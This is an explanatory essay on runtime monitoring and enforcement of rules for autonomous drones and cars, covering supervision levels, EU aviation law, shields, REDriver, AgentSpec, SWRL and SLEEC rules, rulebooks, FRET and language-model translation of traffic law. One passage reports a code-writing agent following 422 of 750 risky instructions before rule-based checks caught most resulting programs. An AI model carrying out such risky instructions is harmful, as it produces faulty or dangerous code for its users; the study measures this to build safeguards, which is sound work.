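# Runtime verification of autonomous vehicles with human-written rules and ontologies

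## Supervising a vehicle without steering it

People can control an autonomous vehicle to different degrees. A remote pilot flies the drone or watches its course, and can change that course at any moment. An approver permits or refuses each action the vehicle proposes. A supervisor sets the goals, limits and rules beforehand and lets the vehicle work out how to reach the goals. The supervisor receives reports along the way and can still give a few coarse commands, such as an order to land. At full autonomy, nobody can give even those commands, or the vehicle ignores them.

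Engineers rank such arrangements on scales. An established one, by Thomas Sheridan, has ten levels and ranks systems by how much they depend on human decisions. *Rule-Based Verification of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Sieber, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes it as running from total manual control to a tenth level at which the system ignores the human. Systems that need a human to approve each action fall somewhere in the middle, and systems that a human supervises fall higher, but below the top. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a six-level scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars, and demands that a human always be in command. On all of these scales, the human has less control at each higher level and the automation can do more. Sieber and colleagues doubt that anyone should build systems at the highest levels. They adopt a definition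 of autonomy from the German author Worpenberg, under which a robot may carry out some or all of its mission alone if a technical supervisor can always shut it down to a low-risk state.

European law draws the line more crudely. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the Union's common rules for civil aviation, the remote pilot of a drone in automated flight can still intervene. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947 defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene" (quoted in Nawaz, 2022, *Autonomy*). A supervisor who can order a landing but cannot alter the course fits neither description well. If ordering a landing counts as intervening, the flight is automated and the supervisor is legally a remote pilot; otherwise, the flight is autonomous. Worpenberg takes the second view, on which the pilot can no longer change course but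 an emergency stop remains possible. A legally autonomous drone can have a supervisor only on that reading.

Nawaz (2024), in *Regulating Autonomy in Civilian Drones*, objects that this scheme is all-or-nothing and leaves out the levels in between, where most of the interesting cases lie. Nawaz (2025), in *Towards regulating human oversight*, calls the definition of "remote pilot" problematic and the treatment of fully autonomous operations paradoxical. In a talk at the University of Oslo, Nawaz traces the paradox partly to the operator's duty to allocate responsibilities even for a flight in which nobody can intervene. This duty may make the special provision for such flights redundant. The word "autonomous" also causes confusion, as an account of this research from the University of Oslo explains. A drone on a pre-programmed route only follows instructions, whereas an autonomous one would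 make decisions. Yet a pre-programmed drone with no link to its pilot meets the European definition of autonomous operation without deciding anything.

According to the Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026), the government would have to amend British law before one person could remotely pilot several drones at once or a drone could switch between piloted and autonomous flight. Supervising a fleet of drones would probably involve both.

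### The argument from responsibility

Sieber and colleagues want to give the supervisor a monitor, meaning a program that reads observations of the vehicle and reports when it breaks a rule. This is *runtime verification*, the checking of a system against stated requirements while it runs. Their case for it comes down to this:

1. A human remains responsible for the drone, however much of the flight is automatic.
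2. That human cannot predict what an autonomous drone will do.
3. That human has few means of commanding it.
4. So the human must at least be able to detect when the drone violates a safety constraint.

The claim about responsibility is partly a demand and partly a description of the law. The demand comes from the pilots' association, which has an obvious interest in keeping humans in command. The legal support is less partisan, since the operator has to allocate responsibilities even for autonomous flights. But an operator can be a company, so the burden doesn't necessarily fall on the person watching the screen. Nawaz would bring the designers more explicitly within the rules. This has some merit, because Aniculaesei (2026), in *Regulatory Frameworks and Development Standards for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, finds that European drone rules regulate by approving operations and do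 not prescribe how manufacturers should develop and verify the system or its software. A supervisor may therefore be held responsible for software whose makers had no prescribed way of verifying it. That is a reason to spread the responsibility more widely and to have some check on the vehicle while it flies.

Unpredictability hardly arises with simple automation, where a planner draws waypoints around a restricted zone and the drone avoids the zone without having any representation of it. It is more of a concern for the drone Sieber and colleagues have in mind, which receives a set of goals in no fixed order and chooses its own way of reaching them. Systems can also behave unpredictably without anything as opaque as machine learning. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a car with three straightforward parts: a planner that draws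 a path, a safety system that brakes when the car strays from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that turns the wheels more slowly at low speed. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car leave its path. The safety system braked, the lower speed tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each part worked as intended, and analysis traced the problem to an unlucky choice of parameters.

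However, the planning software of a self-driving car computes where the car will be at a series of future moments. Another program can read that plan, and may foresee over a few seconds what a person cannot foresee over a whole mission. So the premise, though strong for people over long periods, is much weaker for programs over short ones.

The small number of commands is partly a design decision. The supervisor in the 2024 system has three. Another designer could add "climb twenty metres" or "go round", but each addition would bring back some of the pilot's work, and one attraction of supervision is that a single person without a pilot's training can look after several drones. If the supervisor has no commands at all, as on a strict reading of the European definition, the supervisor cannot act on a report during the flight.

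The argument is weakest in its final step. Sieber and colleagues hold that responsibility obliges the human to *ensure* that the drone violates no constraint, and infer that the human must be able to *determine* any violation. But detecting violations is very different from ensuring that none occur, and they acknowledge that their monitor detects only states in which the unsafe behaviour has already begun. They also concede that it is difficult to prove that anyone knows all the relevant safety constraints, so "any violation" can only mean any violation of a written rule. And if some other device ensured compliance, the human might not need to detect anything. The argument still supports a weaker but useful claim, that a person responsible for a vehicle is better placed with reports of its violations than without them.

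### What the supervisor can do with a report

An obvious objection is that supervisors who are told about a problem without adequate means to respond are held responsible for something they can't control. The supervisor learns that the drone is over an open swimming pool, can do little about it, and is blamed anyway. The report may even make the supervisor's position worse, because they can no longer say they didn't know.

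When the monitor reports a breach, the supervisor can order the drone to return to a safe landing point and land there, order it to land immediately, or ignore the report and let the mission continue. Landing immediately ends the flight wherever the drone is, which in one of the 2024 missions was inside the forbidden zone. Returning also ends the mission, takes longer, and may lead the drone back through the same zone. Ignoring the report is sensible when the breach is slight and about to end by itself, for instance when the drone is still climbing to its required height. None of these responses corrects the fault and lets the mission continue, and the supervisor's reaction time delays any response.

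So the supervisor has some control over how long a violation lasts, but almost none over whether it starts. The complaint is much weaker for harm that builds up over time, such as when a drone lingers above a crowd, because ending the violation sooner reduces the harm. It seems right for harm done in the first instant, such as a collision, because the report comes too late to prevent it. The supervisor does have earlier influence by choosing the mission and rules, and can use the same rules to find out before take-off that a mission is impossible without a violation, but this helps only with problems the supervisor anticipated.

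A reviewer of the 2024 paper suggested discussing how to build the rules into the drone's controller, for example by putting a maximum altitude into the cost function it uses to generate trajectories. Sieber and colleagues declined, replying in the published review record that direct interaction with the drone would require a deep understanding of its architecture and might merge monitoring with control. They prefer "a strict separation" because they want to use the same method on robots on land and at sea, which are built quite differently. The reviewer also suggested behaviour trees, a branching structure from which a robot selects its next action. Sieber and colleagues agreed that these could run faster, and the paper adds that they could support countermeasures. But somebody would have to compile the rules into the tree, and maintaining it would become harder with every new or amended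 rule. When another reviewer complained that the paper contained no numerical performance results, they answered that they weren't trying to beat other approaches on processing time.

These reasons mostly concern portability and upkeep. They don't show that reporting is safer than acting, and the paper calls automatic counteraction a promising extension. One reason does concern safety, however, because a monitor that never acts cannot conflict with safety functions the drone already has. The car whose braking tightened its own steering limit is an example of what such a conflict can do.

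### Letting a program intervene

The alternative is runtime enforcement, in which a program automatically changes the vehicle's action when the vehicle is about to break a rule. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, describes a simple version that places a small component, called an enforcer, between a drone's controller and its motors. The enforcer passes on commands that keep the drone inside its permitted area and replaces any others with a safe command, such as hovering.

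The difficulty lies in defining "safe". It is not enough that the drone is inside the fence now, because a drone close to the edge and moving fast will cross it whatever anyone commands. De Niza and colleagues therefore define a smaller set of *enforceable* states, C, inside the set of safe ones. A state belongs to C if at least one available action leads to another state in C by the end of the next control period. With R(a, s) for the set of states that action a can lead to from state s within one period, the safe actions are

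SafeAct(s) = { a : R(a, s) ⊆ C }.

The enforcer lets an action through if it is in an approved set, and otherwise replaces it with one that is. For a rectangular fence, the enforcer uses a margin along each side, equal to the distance the drone can travel in one period plus the distance it can still drift after the correcting command. Inside the margin, it permits only headings that lead away from the edge.

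Even this fails if the command arrives late. A second component, the temporal enforcer, reserves a little computing time and issues a default command just before the deadline if the main software has produced nothing. De Niza and colleagues tested both components on a small Parrot drone in a laboratory, with six cameras tracking its position and a person steering by game controller in place of unpredictable software. The solver that evaluated the safety conditions had no guaranteed maximum running time and sometimes took too long. When it did, the temporal enforcer took over and kept the drone inside the fence. They don't report how many runs they made, so the test illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its reliability.

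A monitor that only reports would need just the drone's position and the location of the edge for the same fence. The enforcer also needs the distance the drone drifts, the time the slowest computation takes, the safe command for each state, and the power to overwrite commands.

#### Shields for a surveillance drone

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a more ambitious enforcer, the shield, which a program builds from a list of formal requirements. A shield must satisfy the requirements in all circumstances while departing from the original commands as rarely as possible. It must also work with any planner, so it does not rely on the planner's internal workings.

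The example, retold from 2016 and 2017 research, is a drone on a surveillance mission that flies between numbered waypoints. It may fly only to directly connected waypoints and may not stay where communication is poor. It must leave a restricted zone within two time steps, and it may not visit the path of a possible adversary more than once in any three time steps. If a ground sensor reports a target, the drone must visit a suitable waypoint within seven steps, and when the battery runs low, it must be home within ten. The shield sits between the autopilot and everything that sends it waypoints, including the human operator.

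A problem arises when the operator orders the drone to watch a location in the restricted zone and the planner tells it to stay there. After two steps the shield has to send the drone out, to waypoint 15. The planner continues as if the drone were still at waypoint 12 and next commands it to go to waypoint 13, which has no direct connection to 15. The shield must send the drone by way of waypoint 14, and by then the operator may have ordered it back to 12. One correction can therefore leave the planner wrong about the drone's position indefinitely. The researchers wanted a shield that departs from the planner's commands for at most k consecutive steps, but no such shield exists for this mission. They instead use an "admissible" shield, which guarantees a quick recovery wherever that is possible and otherwise recovers as soon as the operator and planner cooperate.

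The example matters for the argument about responsibility because enforcement removes the delay of waiting for a human to react, but can now leave the operator to work out why the drone did something other than what they ordered.

#### REDriver and AgentSpec

Traffic rules are more complicated than a fence, and braking is often the wrong remedy. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) attaches an enforcer to Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. The user writes traffic laws in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "within 3 seconds". REDriver then computes the *robustness* of Apollo's planned trajectory, which is how far the plan is from breaking the law. If the limit is 90 km/h and the plan's top speed is 85, the robustness is 5. If the robustness is zero or below, the plan violates the law.

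When the value drops below a chosen threshold, REDriver finds the earliest moment this happens, calculates which variable most influences the value, and changes that variable. In a worked example, the car is approaching a traffic light that is about to turn red. Six seconds ahead, the robustness is 6.15. The threshold is set at 10 for illustration, and each extra metre from the stop line adds 0.5 to the robustness. REDriver therefore moves the planned position back by (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 metres.

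Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in a simulator, in scenarios chosen because Apollo tended to break Chinese traffic law in them. Apollo alone complied with the law on traffic lights in 40 of 100 runs at a double-lined junction, 18 at a single-direction junction and 45 at a T-junction. With REDriver at the best threshold for each junction, it complied in 99, 96 and 55. The T-junction result was poor because Apollo issues an emergency stop command in heavy traffic, which overrides any planned trajectory, repaired or not. At the other two junctions, many of Apollo's failures came from too much caution, such as stopping at a green light, so enforcement there made the car drive less cautiously. The extra computation took under 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12, and the average repair moved the planned trajectory by less than a metre.

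At the single-direction junction, thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9 gave at least 85 compliant runs. A threshold of 1.0 gave only 35, and REDriver altered over 40 per cent of the planned trajectories, most of them unnecessarily. The tests also left out several laws that the simulator could not support (its car had no working fog lights, for example), and the method assumes that the sensor data are accurate.

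REDriver treats Apollo's planner as a black box, so it changes a position or a speed without checking whether the rest of the trajectory still fits. A proper check would need a physical model of the car, and REDriver's developers say that building one would amount to rebuilding the planner. This supports Sieber and colleagues' reply to their reviewer that intervening well requires knowledge of the particular vehicle.

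*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) makes the rules easier to write. Each has a trigger, a condition to check, and an action to enforce. One driving rule runs whenever the car's state changes. It checks for a vehicle within 10 metres ahead and, if there is one, sets the following distance to 10 metres, the yielding distance to 15 and the overtaking distance to 20. The language is meant mainly for software agents built on large language models, and it offers four kinds of enforcement: stopping the agent, running a predefined action, having the model re-examine its plan, or asking the user. Asking the user again means that a person approves single actions, but only in the cases a rule picks out.

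In eight driving scenarios in which Apollo had broken a law, caused a collision or got stuck, every run with AgentSpec complied. The rules and scenarios came from the same earlier project, so this result shows that the language can express and enforce such rules, but it is little evidence of how well they work in unforeseen situations. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. For an agent controlling a robot arm, hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, but the agent's success rate on harmless tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent.

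In the largest trial, a code-writing agent followed 422 of 750 risky instructions, and the rules caught 333 of the resulting programs. Excluding two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the fault in question, the rules caught 333 of 364, or 91 per cent. On inspection, the researchers let 58 of the 333 through as harmless. An enforcer that simply stopped the agent would have blocked those 58 as well.

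Rules can also contradict each other. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two of Singapore's driving handbooks, one of which advises a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, while the other forbids crossing a double white line. On a narrow road with a badly parked car, a driver can't pass without breaking one of these rules. A monitor that only reports can record the violation and leave the judgement to a person. A monitor that enforces the rules needs them ranked beforehand, or the car may stay stopped behind the obstacle.

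### Oversight before and after the flight

In an oversight model for military drones, Verdiesen assumes that nobody can reach the drone in flight, because of electronic warfare, a broken link or an unprepared operator. The model treats the drone as a black box, with no enforcement on board, so people need no technical insight into its workings. They do all their work before take-off and after landing. Before the flight, they turn their values into norms, and the norms into observable requirements, such as a minimum altitude or an area to avoid, but also an authorisation to obtain or a weather check to carry out. Afterwards, they compare the flight with the requirements, report any deviations, and revise the norms for the next mission.

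The only evidence so far is a simulation of a surveillance mission, which Verdiesen presents as a toy example. It was built with coloured Petri nets, a graphical method for modelling processes. The approach has some appeal as an answer to the charge of responsibility without control, because it asks people to act only when they can. Its drawback is that a violation is not interrupted once it begins, and people can use what they learn from it only on the next flight.

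## Turning a requirement into a checkable rule

Lawmakers write requirements for people, who fill in whatever the wording leaves out. A monitor can only compare recorded values, so someone must first restate each requirement using values the vehicle records, such as its height, its position and the time. Sieber and colleagues use if-then rules for this, partly because they are simple and partly because a person can trace a report back to the conditions that triggered it.

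### Production rules and logical rules

Computer scientists use the word "rule" in two senses. One is the *production rule*, an instruction for changing a store of facts. When the store meets the rule's conditions, the rule "fires" and the program adds facts, deletes facts or issues an error message. A condition can also require that a fact be absent. RuleR, an early monitoring system, and LogFire, which Klaus Havelund presented in 2015, both use production rules. Such rules are useful for keeping track of what has happened. For example, one rule could add the fact "landing ordered" when the supervisor orders a drone to land, and another could delete it when the drone touches down. A third could report an error if the drone heads for a new goal while the fact is still in the store.

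A *logical rule* states that one thing follows from others. In *SWRL*, Horrocks, Patel-Schneider and colleagues (2004) proposed the Semantic Web Rule Language, which adds such rules to OWL, the standard web language for *ontologies*. An ontology is a machine-readable description of the classes, relations and facts in some domain. A *reasoner* is software that derives whatever follows from an ontology and its rules, and it can use a SWRL rule to conclude that drone 1 is in an error state. But no SWRL rule can delete a fact, and adding another rule never cancels a conclusion. If the drone descends again, the error disappears only because other software has replaced the recorded altitude and the reasoner has recomputed all its conclusions.

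Sieber and colleagues take their general description of rules from Havelund, including the ability to delete facts and test for absent ones. But they write their own rules in SWRL, which can do neither. SWRL works for a simple height limit but is less suited to exceptions and permissions, where a rule must check whether a fact is missing.

### The altitude limit in five stages

The worked example is a maximum altitude of 120 metres for a drone of class C3, one of the classes into which European law sorts drones. Sieber and colleagues turn it into a rule in five stages:

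1. Adjust the requirement to the present moment. The limit applies throughout the flight, but the monitor checks one moment at a time, so the requirement becomes "the C3 drone is now at 120 m or lower". Repeating the check covers the rest of the flight.
2. Restate it as "if not, then error". The reason for looking for errors is that a monitor can identify particular violations but cannot show that a flight is safe in every respect.
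3. Assign each term to the ontology. "C3 drone" becomes the class `C3UAV`, a subclass of `UAV` (unmanned aerial vehicle), and "is now at" becomes the relation `hasCurrentAltitude`. Whoever does this has to know the ontology in detail, because a term that only nearly fits would change the requirement.
4. Remove the negation, so that the rule describes the unsafe situation directly.
5. Classify the error as a hazard, a danger or a harm, and give it a degree of severity, so that the supervisor can deal with the worst errors first.

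Removing the negation takes a little Boolean algebra. Let A stand for "the drone is a C3 drone" and B for "its altitude is at most 120 m". After the third stage, the rule reports an error if A and B are not both true, and this can happen in three ways:

¬(A ∧ B) = (¬A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B)

Here, A means that a drone belongs to class C3, and B means that it is flying at or below 120 m. The limit applies only to C3 drones. Sieber and colleagues drop the cases ¬A ∧ B and ¬A ∧ ¬B because belonging to another class is not unsafe. They keep A ∧ ¬B, in which a C3 drone is flying above 120 m.

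This pruning relies on judgement, since the algebra gives no reason to discard any case. The surplus cases arise because the third stage joins A and B with "and", as if the law required every drone to be a C3 drone. Under the actual requirement, if a drone is of class C3, it must stay at or below 120 m. The negation of "if A then B" is A ∧ ¬B, so writing the requirement as a conditional gives the same rule without any pruning.

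Conditions joined by "and" can fail in 2ⁿ − 1 ways, where n is the number of conditions, so adding conditions creates more cases to prune. The full altitude rule has three conditions, since the drone must also have a recorded altitude, which gives seven cases. In one of them, a C3 drone has no recorded altitude. Pruning removes that case along with the others, so the monitor reports nothing if the altimeter fails.

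The finished rule, with shortened variable names, is:

```
C3UAV(?d)
^ hasCurrentAltitude(?d, ?h)
^ swrlb:greaterThan(?h, 120.0)
-> MinorHarm(?d, "maximum altitude exceeded")
```

The question marks indicate variables, and the circumflex means "and". If the ontology contains a C3 drone with a recorded altitude of 130 m, all three conditions hold and the reasoner attaches the error `MinorHarm` to that drone. The text in quotation marks is meant to help the supervisor. Sieber and colleagues acknowledge that "minor" depends on the risk assessment. "Harm" is also debatable, because a drone at 130 m has not yet injured anyone.

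They take the height limit from Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945, but that regulation covers drones as products. It requires a C3 drone either to be unable to climb more than 120 m above its take-off point or to have a system that limits its height to 120 m or to a value the pilot selects. The limit on flying comes from Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, which requires drones in the "open" category (low-risk flights that need no authorisation) to stay within 120 m of the closest point of the earth's surface. They may fly higher close to an artificial obstacle taller than 105 m if whoever is responsible for the obstacle requests it.

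So the rule does not quite match the law, which can happen even when all five stages go smoothly. It misses open-category drones of other classes, and it reports a violation when a C3 drone is lawfully flying higher under an authorisation. The relation `hasCurrentAltitude` also doesn't specify whether altitude is measured from the ground, the take-off point or sea level, and on a hillside these measurements can differ by more than the limit.

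### A rule with conditions

German air traffic law allows drones to fly over outdoor swimming pools only outside opening hours. The same five stages give a rule that combines the drone's position with the time:

```
UAV(?d)
^ isAbove(?d, Outdoor-Pool_1)
^ hasTimeStamp(?d, ?t)
^ swrlb:greaterThanOrEqual(?t, "09:00:00")
^ swrlb:lessThanOrEqual(?t, "17:00:00")
-> MediumDanger(?d, "above Outdoor-Pool_1 when open")
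```

The rule applies to any drone but only one pool, and Sieber and colleagues write a second rule for the pool on their test field. They avoid "or" within a rule so that each rule identifies a single cause of unsafe behaviour. This makes the reports clear but requires more rules. It would be better to store each pool's opening and closing times in the ontology and have one general rule look them up. Opening hours could then be changed in the ontology without editing a rule.

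The published rule also gives the two times a data type that requires a date. Neither time has one, so a strict reasoner would reject them. Because the rule checks the time of day but not the date, it would report a danger at ten in the morning in January, when an outdoor pool is probably closed.

### What the wording leaves open

A requirement that gives a height in metres is among the easiest to turn into a checkable rule. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) puts the British Rules of the Air at some 15,000 words and describes formalising them all as impractical. An earlier project by Webster and colleagues formalised three short passages. One requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right if there is "danger of collision", so a programmer must decide at what distance and closing speed the danger begins. Another requires left turns near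 an aerodrome unless the pilot has been told otherwise. Somebody must define the boundary of that area, and the monitor needs a record of what the controller told the drone.

Road traffic law also uses imprecise terms. Researchers who formalised German overtaking rules had to supply their own meaning for "endangered", a step they call concretisation. This step is hard to avoid, but it has a programmer settle a question that the lawmaker left open, perhaps deliberately.

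A monitor cannot check some requirements as they are written. Sogokon and colleagues mention regulations that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill can do, which nobody can currently formalise. They also point out that aviation authorities often express safety as a rate, such as deaths per 100,000 flight hours. A monitor that checks one flight cannot detect a violation of a rate, so somebody first has to derive limits for single flights from the rate.

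Even a word as ordinary as "and" can be ambiguous. The British Highway Code tells drivers to go slowly on streets where there are likely to be "pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars". *Formalisation Memories* (Qiu, Lu and Schafer, 2024) shows that a literal translation of "and" would let a car speed past children playing between parked cars as long as there were no cyclists. The drafters clearly meant "or". Yet a manufacturer could defend the literal version, because breaking the rule can lead to punishment and courts interpret ambiguous criminal rules in favour of the accused. Two manufacturers could therefore program their cars differently and each have a reasonable legal argument.

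The text of a rule also doesn't always state its exceptions. Qiu and colleagues imagine a police officer who finds a car outside a school with a bomb on the back seat and has to drive it away as fast as possible. The general law of necessity would excuse the speeding, although the speed limit doesn't mention it. A supervisor could ignore a report of the speeding, but an enforcer would slow the car down.

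Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers share databases of earlier formalisations, like the databases translators use. Each entry would hold the legal phrase, its formal version, and any rival version with the reasons for it. This wouldn't settle how to interpret "and", but it would at least let a supervisor see that somebody had chosen an interpretation.

### Exceptions with "unless"

Designers of care robots and other machines that work closely with people have developed a language in which exceptions are easier to write. It is called SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements for Autonomous Agents*, introduced a framework that uses it both to specify rules and to check them for consistency. One rule for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive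 impairment, given by Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, is:

```
when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

The part after "unless" is a *defeater*, a circumstance in which the basic rule doesn't apply. It may name a different response, as here, or just cancel the rule. A rule can have several defeaters, and if more than one applies, the outermost takes precedence. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) also describes an "otherwise" clause, which provides a fallback response.

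Sieber and colleagues' rules name an error, whereas SLEEC rules prescribe an action, so a monitor for a SLEEC rule would report an error when the required action doesn't happen in time. SLEEC rules are attractive for a supervisor because an exception can go at the end of a rule. For example, the altitude rule could end with "unless nearTallObstacle". In SWRL, the rule's author would have to build the exception into the rule's conditions.

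"Unless" can be ambiguous when a rule has more than one exception. Logicians often read "p unless q" as "p or q". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that with two exceptions, q and r, the rule could mean either p ∨ q ∨ r or (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r). These are not equivalent, because only the first holds when q is true and p and r are false. The paper recommends replacing "unless" with an explicit if-then-else structure. SLEEC's rule of precedence serves a similar purpose if the people writing the rules know about it.

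Rules that are sensible on their own can also conflict. Calinescu and colleagues give two more rules for the same robot. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the person on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during those four minutes. Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must then call within three minutes of the fall, but it must not call until four minutes after the fall. Any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall creates this conflict. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which removes the conflict. (Their explanation treats the original ban as three minutes, but the remedy works either way.) Another weakness is that the ban also applies when the person is unconscious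 and so cannot assent.

Software can find such conflicts before anyone uses the rules. SLEEC-TK, for example, compares rules in pairs. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that examines the whole set. The tool looks for conflicts, redundant rules, and sets that are too strict or too weak. To check whether a set is too weak, it needs a list of undesirable events and searches for a situation in which one occurs even though the robot obeys every rule.

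Kolyakov and colleagues asked eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist, a doctor and two engineers, to write rules in SLEEC. The tool found 40 problems in their 233 rules. Participants also forgot to define events, chose wrong data types and mistyped names, and the early version of the tool didn't show where the mistakes were. In a later trial, all four participants resolved problems faster with an improved version. Four people is a very small group, but the first result shows that a language resembling English does not by itself prevent mistakes.

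### Ranking rules that conflict

Conflicts don't always come from careless drafting. The Singapore handbooks on parked cars and double white lines are an example. A *rulebook*, a method from the self-driving car company nuTonomy, deals with such conflicts by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rule as a function

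r : Ξ → ℝ₊

where Ξ is the set of possible outcomes, including the movements of everyone else on the road. The value r(x) measures how badly outcome x violates the rule, and zero means full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, r(x) could be the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. A car that has to break the limit will then break it as little as possible. The altitude rule in SWRL has no such measure and gives the same `MinorHarm` at 121 m and at 300 m.

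A rulebook is a set of these rules with a partial ranking. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. Suppose a car cannot stop before an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double line. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying on its side of the line, the car crosses the line.

A rulebook may leave some pairs of rules unranked. For example, a car may be able to squeeze past an obstacle within its lane or leave the lane to give the obstacle more room. If the rulebook doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance, it implies no preference between the two paths. Developers can then rank lane keeping higher to make the car squeeze past, or clearance higher to make it leave the lane. Censi and colleagues prove that adding such a priority, or adding a new rule at the bottom of the ranking,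 preserves all the strict preferences the rulebook already implied. An authority could therefore issue a basic rulebook and let each country refine it.

Ranking the rules is the hard part. Censi and colleagues would ideally leave it to national regulation after public debate, with good reason. One of their sample rulebooks puts avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding collisions that others cause. Under that ranking, a car with an obstacle ahead and an oncoming vehicle in the other lane stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. That might be the right choice, but it partly reflects who would be liable.

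A rulebook's results also depend on how violations are measured. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026) formalises 19 driving rules, including one on keeping a distance from other vehicles. If the score is the largest shortfall in distance at any moment, it favours a car that is always slightly too close over one that comes very close once. Adding up all the shortfalls can reverse this ranking. The English rule "keep your distance" doesn't specify which measure to use. Chang and colleagues checked their formalised rules and rankings against a public dataset of which trajectories people preferred, and found good agreement. Few people who formalise traffic rules have made such a check.

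A simple way to score a drive against a whole rulebook is to count each broken rule as 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. In a rulebook of four rules, a collision counts 2³ = 8 and passing too close on the right counts 2⁰ = 1, so a drive with both scores 9. A supervisor of several vehicles could use this score to decide which report to read first. The labels hazard, danger and harm also rank reports, but more coarsely.

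### Structured English

Few supervisors will want to write SWRL or temporal logic. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, lets them write in a restricted form of English called FRETISH and translates the result into temporal logic. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, use the example of a drone that must stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from any other aircraft. In FRETISH this becomes roughly:

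```
in flight_mode the aircraft shall always satisfy
(horizontal_intruder_distance > 250 |
 vertical_intruder_distance > 50)
```

The sentence has fixed slots. "In flight_mode" is the scope, "the aircraft" is the component, "always" is the timing and the rest is the required response. An optional slot holds a condition for when the requirement applies. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) lists a newer slot for a probability and describes checks for whether any system could meet the requirements. As the user types, FRET colours the slots, explains the sentence in words and draws a diagram of when the requirement applies. The user can also test the requirement on sample sequences of values, and so can notice a mistake without reading the logic.

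Mistakes are easy to make even here. Dutle and colleagues first describe the drone's setting as 250 feet horizontally "and" 50 feet vertically, but write "or" in the requirement. With "and", two aircraft at the same height would violate the requirement even if they were miles apart. The formal version also uses "greater than" where the English has "at least", so it reports a violation at exactly 250 feet.

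A tool called Ogma translates the temporal logic into a specification for Copilot, a NASA system that generates monitors in C. The monitor runs on the drone and alerts the operator to violations. Dutle and colleagues describe this as work in progress. One difficulty was that new requirements needed new code, which someone had to install on the drone before the flight. They suggest preparing monitors for common requirements with the numbers left blank. FRET has since been used well beyond this project, and *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reviews four case studies whose requirements were used in several kinds of verification, including runtime verification.

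Unlike the five stages, FRET doesn't require the author to negate the requirement. The author writes what must hold, and the software works out what counts as a violation. The names in a FRETISH requirement are arbitrary, as Dutle and colleagues note, so someone must still connect `vertical_intruder_distance` to an actual signal in the drone. An ontology at least records that a C3 drone is a kind of drone and that a pool is a kind of zone, whereas in FRET these would just be names.

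### Translation by language models

A supervisor could also ask a language model to turn the regulation into a rule. Results up to 2024 were encouraging but well short of reliable. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that TR2MTL, which used GPT-4, translated traffic rules into temporal logic with 72.91 per cent accuracy.

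In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 translates traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. They used 20 rules that German courts derived from the solid white line road marking. They gave the model a list of 60 predefined terms and judged each result by hand. The model got 12 rules right when given 19 worked examples in ordinary English, and 11 when given the same number in a controlled form of English. It got 15 right with no examples when told to identify who may do what and describe the traffic scene before writing the code.

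The errors resemble those people make. In a rule about a lane for traffic "going straight ahead or turning left", the model replaced "or" with "and" when it translated from ordinary English. All three methods missed the causal link in a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban because Prolog has no built-in way to express "until". For vague terms, the model invented conditions such as `safe_distance` without defining what distance is safe. The translations also did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

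A difference of three or four rules out of 20 is too small to rank the methods with confidence, and it is weak evidence against structured English, which has done better elsewhere. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports that an initial translation into FRETISH made the final logic significantly more accurate in one project, and cites other research in which intermediate forms brought gains of 18 to 43 per cent. In the German test, the controlled English only loosely followed its official grammar, and no tool like FRET checked it.

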